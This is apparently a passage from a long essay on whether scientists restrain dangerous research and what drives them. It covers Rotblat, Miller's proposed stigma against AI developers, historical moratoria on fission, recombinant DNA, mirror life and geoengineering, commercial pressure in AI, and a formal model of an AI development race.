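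Few people could have known why Rotblat left Los Alamos. *Rotblat Account* describes how the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, less than seven months before Los Alamos tested the first bomb.

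His departure did not slow the work, and Nielsen thinks he knew it wouldn't. When he asked other scientists why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers.

Leaving Los Alamos did Rotblat's career surprisingly little harm. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) describes how James Chadwick, who had led the British team there, welcomed him back to Liverpool and planned a large new accelerator with him. Rotblat lost esteem among physicists later, by leaving their field for medicine, even though he did so to treat the sick. Chadwick warned him that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never be elected if he took a post at a London medical college. Rotblat took the post, and the Society did not elect him until he was 86,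 after Brown mentioned the omission to a historian who knew the physicist Rudolf Peierls.

Rotblat is known mostly for what he did next. He signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 on the danger of nuclear weapons, and he helped found and lead the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. *A brief history* credits the conferences with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nielsen argues that many people are probably alive today because of these treaties, and that Rotblat was arguably the hero of the Manhattan Project.

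The size of the contribution is hard to judge, because the Cuban missile crisis had also given both governments a strong reason to negotiate, but Rotblat plausibly did far more to limit nuclear weapons by campaigning than by leaving Los Alamos. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize equally with Pugwash for efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. Officially, he left Los Alamos in 1944 because he was worried about his wife, so a committee relying only on that account would have had no reason to honor him for leaving.

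Rotblat is a poor test of whether honouring restraint works. People remember his departure because he later became famous for something else. Somebody who left another weapons project for equally good reasons, and then taught quietly for forty years, would probably be unknown. The prize also came half a century too late to influence anybody at Los Alamos, though it may have encouraged later scientists.

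Even Rotblat's reasons for leaving are open to some doubt. Brown describes the circumstances of his departure as "far more complicated" than the account Rotblat published 40 years later, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers he left behind are inconsistent with parts of his story. A prize committee would have even more trouble judging the motives of a living scientist whose work was still secret.

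Physicists also disagree about which choice deserved the honour. John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, said he regretted not building the bomb sooner. Nielsen admires both Wheeler and Rotblat, and thinks Rotblat was right but isn't completely certain.

### Miller's case for stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants to take prestige away from people who keep developing the technology. In a speech to American conservatives, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he called for a global campaign "to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He also wants regulation and treaties, but doubts they will come quickly enough, or work at all, without moral outrage behind them.

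Miller's argument starts from the premise that people blame individuals much more readily than they blame competition or bad incentives. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he argues that nobody will believe a campaigner who says an industry may kill everyone's children but stays friendly with the people who work in it.

He also thinks AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to stigma, because they are used to being admired and could easily find well-paid work elsewhere in computing. Stigma spreads by association, so he expects investors, suppliers and even landlords to keep their distance. He rules out violence and would welcome back anyone who left and blew the whistle on a former employer.

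Critics object that the target is too broad. Miller exempts narrow AI, such as the matchmaking software of a company he advises, but he includes safety researchers at the leading AI companies because he regards their research as mostly public relations. If he is wrong, stigma would drive out some of the people best placed to notice a danger. One reply to *A plea* proposed condemning the work and the companies' goals without calling every employee evil, since calling people evil closes off conversation and gradual changes of mind. Miller answered that a decade of respectful conversation had failed. Such conversation has not stopped the race, but that is weak evidence that hostility would do better.

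Pay is another difficulty. Miller says AI companies pay people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, enough to make them ignore their qualms. He takes this as a reason for stigma, because campaigners cannot cancel the salaries but can make the jobs less admired. The companies could respond by paying more. The first people to leave would probably be those who care most about what others think, and the ones who stayed would be harder to influence. Miller has observed this kind of selection in other controversial fields, where the researchers who remain tend to be thick-skinned. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the campaign is meant to deter, replied to *A plea* that it would probably not work and that it gave no reason to engage with its supporters.

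Ostracism also works best among people who know one another, but AI research is international. A researcher in Beijing will not lose friends because of opinion in Washington. Miller replies that the United States and China are racing toward the same disaster, so neither would want to cheat on a ban once both understood this. This argument holds if both governments are nearly certain that they could not control a superintelligence. If either sees a fair chance of controlling one, it will still be tempted to cheat.

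Miller's speech shows how hard it is to build even a national coalition. Miller described AI developers as mostly liberal atheists and counted rationalists, a community that has long worried about AI, among the enemies of religion. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the risks of AI, objected that this demonised many of the people who had done the most work on AI safety. Liberals might also start to defend AI if they heard that conservatives considered it a liberal project.

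Miller cites human cloning as a case where stigma made bans easy. Sandberg's explanation is that hardly anybody wanted clones. That makes cloning a poor guide to AI, which many people want.

### Objections from scientific freedom

Measures that discourage dangerous research can discourage harmless research too. The philosopher David Resnik argues that the threat of censorship alone can do this. Scientists who cannot predict what a regulator will consider dangerous avoid any research that comes close. Evans and colleagues add that regulators have a reason to be too strict. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but is unlikely to thank them for a cure that comes years later from a laboratory they left alone.

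Some of the lost research would have made people safer, since dual-use biology also produces vaccines and tests for natural diseases. Scientists are bad at predicting which work will turn out to be useful or dangerous. In the 1960s few people expected research on bacterial enzymes to give biologists their basic tool for cutting DNA. In 2001 an Australian team reported that it had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination.

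Censors can also misuse their powers. Evans and colleagues cite officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried to suppress data on climate change in 2003. Public ridicule carries a similar risk. Senator William Proxmire's "Golden Fleece" award mocked federally funded projects that sounded wasteful, but many turned out to be very useful.

Evans and colleagues accept these dangers but don't think they justify complete freedom to publish. They argue that if a laboratory found an easy way to make something as deadly and contagious as smallpox, a government could rightly restrict the method to people who needed it to prepare defences. They would limit the censor in ways borrowed from free speech law. The regulator should be independent of the agencies that fund the research. The US biosecurity board isn't, because the National Institutes of Health chooses its members and funds much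 of the work it reviews. The harshest restrictions would have to serve a compelling interest, cover no more than necessary, and be the least restrictive means available.

They also draw on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's 1972 theory of free expression to limit what may count as a danger. Scanlon thought people could reasonably accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, because it leaves them free to decide what to believe, but could reasonably reject a ban on advocating revolution, even if it prevented as much violence. By the same reasoning, a government may withhold the recipe for a pandemic virus but not climate data it finds inconvenient. This would reassure most scientists, though probably not those who work on viruses, since somebody must still decide which recipes are too dangerous.

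The practical objections to banning research partly support using prestige instead. Legislators often define science badly: after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, bills in several US states appeared to outlaw identical twins. Laws can also outlast the knowledge behind them. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, and it did not fix the rule until 1996, decades after scientists had found traces of possible carcinogens in most foods. A professional code is easier to revise. A scientist can escape a national ban by moving abroad, but will keep a bad reputation among colleagues.

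Evans and colleagues are less willing to rely on scientists' own judgment. Researchers and editors may lack the classified information they need to assess a threat, and both gain from publishing. For the most dangerous work, Evans and colleagues suggest classified laboratories, which can make up for lost public credit with higher pay, better equipment and problems that outsiders aren't allowed to work on. These rewards could satisfy a scientist who cares more about the problem than about fame, but the laboratories would do little about private companies, which fund a growing share of biology and often fall outside rules attached to public funding.

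Stigma has none of the safeguards that Evans and colleagues ask of a government. A crowd has no duty to use the least restrictive means, and the people it condemns have nowhere to appeal. Miller's best evidence that stigma can slow a field comes from behaviour genetics and research on intelligence and sex differences, where he says activists drove away students and funding. He thinks a campaign against AI would do more good than those campaigns did. If he is right about their effects, stigma can hold back a field whether or not it is dangerous.

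## Cases in which scientists restrained their own research

Scientists have sometimes tried to stop dangerous work themselves, without the offer of a prize or the threat of ostracism. Four well-known attempts concern nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, mirror life and solar geoengineering. They are hard to compare because a field can fail to advance for reasons other than restraint. For example, nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium, so the fact that none exists is weak evidence of restraint.

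### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists then wanted to know how many new neutrons each split nucleus released. If an average of $k$ of them go on to split another nucleus, the $n$th generation of the chain reaction contains about $k^n$ fissions. With $k$ below 1 the reaction dies out. With $k=2$, the eightieth generation alone contains

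$$2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

fissions, which use up about half a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. Anyone planning a bomb would therefore want the neutron count first.

Leo Szilard, who had already kept his own patent on the chain reaction secret, feared that Germany would build a bomb before anyone else. In February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also looking for neutrons released by fission, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. The Paris team published anyway, reporting in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends tried again by cable, offering to hold back American papers if the French team did the same. Joliot-Curie replied that he had considered the question and thought it best to publish. In April his team announced that each fission released 3.5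 neutrons on average. The true figure was about one lower, but still easily enough for a chain reaction.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* attributes the failure to "credit-hungry physicists". Credit did matter in Paris, but Joliot-Curie had other reasons to publish. News of American results had already reached the press, he doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet, and he thought openness was part of science. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, also disliked secrecy but went along with it.

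Governments reacted quickly. Before the end of April, the German education ministry had held a secret meeting on military uses of fission, and Japan had begun its own study. Some of this would have happened anyway, because any good laboratory could have repeated the measurement within weeks.

Szilard then devised a plan that took the priority rule into account. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, and the journals would record the date of each discovery but hold back sensitive papers until it was safe to print them. This was hard to organise, but by 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the US National Research Council, was persuading editors to send him papers on fission for review. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed the discovery of neptunium, which pointed the way to plutonium, and British physicists complained. After that, American journals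 published very little of use to a bomb-maker. The arrangement stayed voluntary for about two years, until the Manhattan Project took over in 1942 and the government imposed secrecy.

Secrecy about graphite may have slowed the German nuclear programme, but it was probably not the main reason Germany never had a bomb. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it good for slowing them down in a reactor, and they kept the result unpublished. A few months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged. If Fermi's figure had been published, somebody in Germany would probably have looked for the impurity. But at least one German physicist suspected it anyway, and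 the army seems to have thought purer graphite too expensive. German officials also decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

In the Soviet Union, the American physicists' silence about fission drew attention to the work it was meant to hide. Early in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to his work on fission. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues also noticed the drop in papers and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously. Soviet spies were already reporting from Britain, so the missing papers probably served mainly to confirm an existing suspicion.

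Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the researcher Katja Grace's view that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace adds that they probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research might lead. Her assessment seems fair. The 1939 appeal failed outright, but the 1940 scheme worked better because it let physicists keep credit for their discoveries, and because by then Germany had overrun much of Europe and few physicists in America wanted to help it.

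### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The monkey virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals. Other biologists worried about what would happen if a gut bacterium carrying its genes escaped, and Berg put off inserting the hybrid into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a practical way to put recombinant DNA into bacteria, so many ordinary laboratories could soon do such experiments.

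Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy gave the job to a committee under Berg. One member, David Baltimore, recalled that for some experiments "we didn't want to see them done at all". In July 1974 the committee published an open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would give them genes from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call the result the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

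Biologists generally seem to have complied with the letter, though nobody had the power to punish those who ignored it. The request was easier to accept than Szilard's. Everyone stopped at once, so nobody expected to lose a discovery to a rival, and a conference to decide what came next was only months away. Most American biologists in the field also depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the Academy had asked Berg's group to advise it on rules.

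The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 scientists attended, with a handful of lawyers and journalists. In four days they agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The general halt had lasted about seven months.

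In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. The NIH loosened them over the following years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, quotes his complaint that biologists were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Watson said he would rather eat grams of bacteria carrying recombinant DNA than have a neighbour's dog lick him. He turned out to be broadly right about the bacteria, but nobody could have been sure in 1974, and finding out delayed research by only a few months.

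A more lasting criticism concerns the agenda, which the organisers kept to laboratory safety, deliberately leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later credited the meeting's success to this focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Blue and Hogan argue that it meant the people who stood to gain from the technology decided which worries counted, and left the public to accept their answer. Leaving out weapons was a serious omission, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs.

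Some members of the public insisted on having a say. On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether the city should allow the research at all. A board of citizens met twice a week that autumn, listened to scientists on both sides, and recommended stricter rules than the federal ones. The city adopted them in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This suggests that non-experts could handle the subject, though the board had Asilomar's technical work to start from.

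Berg was probably right that a wider agenda would have made agreement much harder to reach in four days. But scientists still had to face the questions that Asilomar left out. In 2000 several of the original organisers met again and agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biology, because opinions had polarised and too many scientists now had money at stake. In 2015 Berg helped organise a similar meeting about editing the genes of human embryos. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, for which he served three years in prison.

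### Mirror life, since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In mirror life, both would be reversed. Chemists already make single mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Some scientists fear that the same quality would protect a whole mirror bacterium from immune systems, antibiotics, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

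Researchers had warned about this in *Science* as early as 1992, but funders in the United States, China and Europe still supported work toward mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million to a team that hoped to build them. The team included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota.

The present alarm about mirror life began largely with Kevin Esvelt of MIT, an outsider to that work. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt in 2019 to study biosecurity, including mirror life. The more he read about microbes and immunity, the more worried he became. Over dinner in February 2022, he explained his reasoning to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake, but Relman didn't find one.

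On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, backed by a 299-page technical report, and concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Adamala, one of the 38, had spent years working towards mirror cells, as had some of her co-authors. She told Zadeh that her change of mind "was very gradual". Her example is the best evidence in this case of scientists giving up something they wanted, but the goal was distant, and they could not have built the organism that year or the next.

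Several biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas thinks they would starve or lose out to natural organisms, because most food would have the wrong handedness. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors of the technical report, answers that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness at all. His argument comes down to two rates. If bacteria divide at rate $b$ and die at rate $d$, a population grows as

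$$e^{(b-d)t}.$$

Scarce food would lower the division rate $b$ of mirror bacteria, but a lack of predators would lower their death rate $d$. They would spread as long as $b$ stayed above $d$, however slowly they divided. Nobody has measured either rate, and measuring them directly would require making the organism.

In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin disputes the claims about medicine. Short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and Perrin says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in computer simulations that few existing antibiotics would work. Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that the evidence about immunity is less certain. The centre is now funding experiments on both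 questions, using only harmless mirror molecules.

Restraint on mirror-life research has so far come mostly from funders. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has asked for clear red lines. According to United Nations University, the board considers the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

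As of February 2026 no major scientific body had declared a moratorium on mirror-life research, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Fady wants to start with a narrow moratorium that covers only research intended to create mirror life. It would stop almost no current work, since nobody is known to be doing such research. It might still be worth having, because agreement would be much harder to reach once somebody had a project to protect.

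The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) collects the views of scientists who met for two days in Washington in September 2025 without trying to reach a consensus. Some thought that significant evidence about the threat was lacking, and one said it was premature to settle on measures to reduce the risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the 2024 warning, requested the workshop, and the foundation that paid for Esvelt's research also supports the Fund. Although one donor's influence on the debate might reasonably worry a reader, the workshop gave doubters plenty of room.

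The sharpest disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs much more cheaply. It would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade. In 2025 he wrote that his laboratory was still years away, and he has warned against hasty bans. Some scientists told the World Health Organization that the mirror ribosome should be a red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ellington, who opposes a broad halt, also told the Washington workshop that it might be one. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, said at a panel that he too preferred narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). So the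 sceptics and the alarmed agree more than their public statements suggest. Oehm wants to draw the line early, with good reason, because if it comes just before the disaster, even crossing it slightly is too much.

The United States Government (2026) has set the strictest rule so far. Its policy of 20 July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and prohibits federal funding for it. Researchers and institutions that break the policy can lose their grants immediately and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes and exempts most work done purely on computers. The government concedes that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation.

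Mirror life does not exist yet. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) repeated the common estimate that scientists might be able to make it in ten to 30 years, so their two years of restraint have not been tested much. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, thinks funders and publishers will have to enforce any halt, and expects even that to stop only "legitimate progress". In 2017, the US government lifted its three-year pause on funding experiments with dangerous viruses, and new papers appeared so quickly that it seemed to her the work had continued in the background.

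### Solar geoengineering, since 2006

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to imitate the effect of a volcanic eruption, which aircraft could do. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put some 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

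Climate scientists avoided studying ways to cool the planet artificially partly because they worried about side effects, such as changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. They also worried that if the cooling stopped suddenly, decades of hidden warming would arrive within a few years. Another reason was that governments might put less effort into cutting emissions if the public heard of a cheap way to cool the planet. This reason is unusual because it makes the research itself dangerous even if nobody ever uses the result.

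A few scientists had published on sulphur injection since the 1970s, but most avoided it because their colleagues disapproved and there was hardly any money for it. No letter or conference had established this taboo. The disapproval weakened considerably in August 2006, when Paul Crutzen published an essay on the method in the journal *Climatic Change*. Crutzen had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, so nobody could easily dismiss him as a crank or a friend of the oil industry. He argued that attempts to cut emissions had failed badly and that cleaning up air pollution would make warming worse, because the pollution was reflecting sunlight. He still hoped that emission cuts would make sulphur injection unnecessary.

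Some colleagues urged Paul Crutzen not to publish his 2006 essay on solar geoengineering. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended publication and suggested that scientists study the idea freely while agreeing not to try it on a large scale. The number of papers on the subject reportedly rose more than twentyfold in the following years, most of them describing computer models. One prominent scientist was thus enough to end a decades-old norm against such research, though many others were probably ready to follow by then. It is hard to say whether he was right to publish. Nobody has shown that the research weakened climate policy, and it has produced a much better account of the side effects.

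Restraint lasted longer for outdoor geoengineering experiments. In Britain, the SPICE team planned to spray a small amount of water from a balloon one kilometre up, to test a delivery system. They cancelled the test in 2012, after protests and a dispute over a patent application by people connected with the project. Harvard's SCoPEx team hoped to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight without dust in northern Sweden in 2021. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024. That same year, the city of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers who were spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier.

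None of these tests could have affected the climate. Opponents objected to what the tests might lead to, and to scientists deciding without them. Since 2022 several hundred academics have signed an open letter asking governments to refuse public money for solar geoengineering and to ban outdoor experiments. Other researchers think this would leave the world ignorant when a desperate government decides to try it.

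Start-ups have been much less patient. In 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Baja California without asking the Mexican government or telling scientists in the field. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" for each gram it releases, though the amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company continued them in the United States. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious effort. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, and has said that it would deploy it only for governments.

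Harvard stopped because it had an independent committee that listened to objections, while Iseman had no committee. Scientists who are open about their plans give opponents time to organise, so social pressure perversely falls hardest on the people who would probably have been the most careful.

### Restraint, inability and lack of interest

Voluntary restraint is best judged by cases in which scientists could do the work, wanted to do it, and stopped. Recombinant DNA research is the clearest example. By 1974 biologists had the tools and many exciting experiments to do with them, but they waited seven months. The American physicists of 1940 also qualify, although they were withholding papers from a likely enemy while continuing the research.

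Mirror life does not pass this test yet, because nobody can make it. Scientists also have little reason to want it. As Oehm told BBC Science Focus, mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, so scientists lose almost nothing by giving up the bacteria. Geoengineering is a mixed case. The taboo before 2006 stopped some curious people, but many climate scientists just thought the idea was foolish. Nobody has cooled the planet since then, partly because no existing aircraft can carry enough material high enough, and partly because no government has badly wanted to.

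The unilateralist's curse was harder to avoid in 1939 than in 1974, although far fewer laboratories had to agree. In April 1939 only about three teams had the crucial neutron measurements, but each decided separately whether to publish them, and any one of them could do so. Many more laboratories could have broken the 1974 moratorium, but they had all read the same letter and expected the same conference to settle the matter, and most of the American ones depended on the same funder. In 1939 Joliot-Curie had no such assurance that the other teams would withhold their results.

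Whether restraint lasts also depends on how much people give up by waiting, which can change over time. The 1974 halt ended before scientists had to give up much. The geoengineering taboo had no end date, and it became harder to defend every year that emissions rose. Holding back on mirror life requires little sacrifice today, but that may change. If Zhu or somebody else makes a working mirror ribosome, the next steps towards a mirror cell could be worth money to anyone making mirror drugs. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who helped to raise the alarm, told Zadeh that he can imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained, but he calls perfect containment a myth.

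## How commercial pressure changes scientists' choices

Once somebody can sell the results of dangerous research, a scientist who holds back gives up money as well as credit. Commercialisation moves research into companies, or brings it under the influence of patents, equity and investors. Some of the resulting pressures speed up the work, while others hide its risks or weaken the professional norms that voluntary restraint depends on.

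### Pay, secrecy and equipment

Owning part of a company can make a scientist far richer than a salary can. In 1976, Herbert Boyer put $500 into founding Genentech, an early genetic engineering company. Soon after it sold shares to the public in October 1980, his stake was worth more than $60 million.

The best measurements of how such money affects scientists concern openness. In 1997 the health policy researcher David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of more than 2,000 life scientists at American universities. About a fifth had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a lead and slowing the spread of results they didn't like. Scientists who were commercialising their research had about three times the odds of delaying. This suggests that money weakens the norm of sharing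 results and sometimes leads scientists to hide unwelcome ones, though secretive scientists may also be more likely to go into business.

A patent eventually makes an invention public, but a company can keep a trade secret indefinitely. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) criticizes how three AI results were released in October 2026. Individual scientists had received the results before the release, and one announcement did not name the only scientist contacted.

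Investors' deadlines speed up work and also change which work gets done. A patent lasts about 20 years, whether or not the product is on sale, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell a drug under patent. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies favoured trials of drugs for late-stage cancers, which give results quickly, over trials for early-stage ones. The bias was weaker in publicly funded trials. The same deadlines probably discourage research on harms that take decades to appear.

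Dependence on a sponsor can affect what scientists find. Turner and Chubin (2020) write in *The Changing Temptations of Science* that results that confirm a sponsor's hopes tend to bring more funding. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that drug trials funded by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions.

In AI, scientists also depend on companies for equipment. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Large firms' presence in AI research grew even though large firms in general had been withdrawing from basic research for three decades, according to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020).

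AI researchers have followed the computing equipment into industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States going into industry rose from about 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Companies speed up the work by giving these researchers far more computing power than a university could. Researchers who leave universities also escape the influence of colleagues and public funders, which most of the restraint in biology relied on.

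The move also affects which risks researchers study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for research on AI safety and reliability than any of the leading universities examined in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Corporate researchers concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release, and pay less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use.

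Lobbying influences the rules for research rather than the research itself. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and biologists and universities lobbied against the strictest. None became law, so private companies stayed outside the federal guidelines. The effect of lobbying on risk is easier to measure in banking. The economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel found that American lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules before the 2008 crisis also made riskier loans and did worse in the crash.

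### A model of the race

Scientists and companies under these pressures have the most reason to hurry when a rival might finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. The model was meant for AI, but it fits any technology with a large prize for coming first.

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its project then succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

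A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins and succeeds, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

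$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu=1$, each chooses a safety level of $s=0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public, and that the leader's is 0.7 and the rival's is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of just 0.2, because the rival could then overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, but with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities is 67 percent.

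The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when $\mu=1$:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less rivalry between teams makes the race safer. The race is also safer when a team doesn't know how close its rivals are, because it can't tell how much safety it needs to give up. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of skill set at $\mu=5$ and rivalry at $e=0.5$, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to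 1.3 percent with five.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Its teams choose their level of safety once, all dislike each other equally, and face no customers, courts or regulators. More safety always slows a team down in the model, although in practice a reliable system can be easier to develop further. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. Many accidents mainly ruin the company that caused them, which gives it more reason to be careful than the model assumes.

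*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing may provoke a rival who would otherwise have gone slowly, and it increases the racer's own risk of disaster. If these drawbacks are large enough, going slowly is in each side's own interest.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers race each other in a game of repeated choices. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general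 attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

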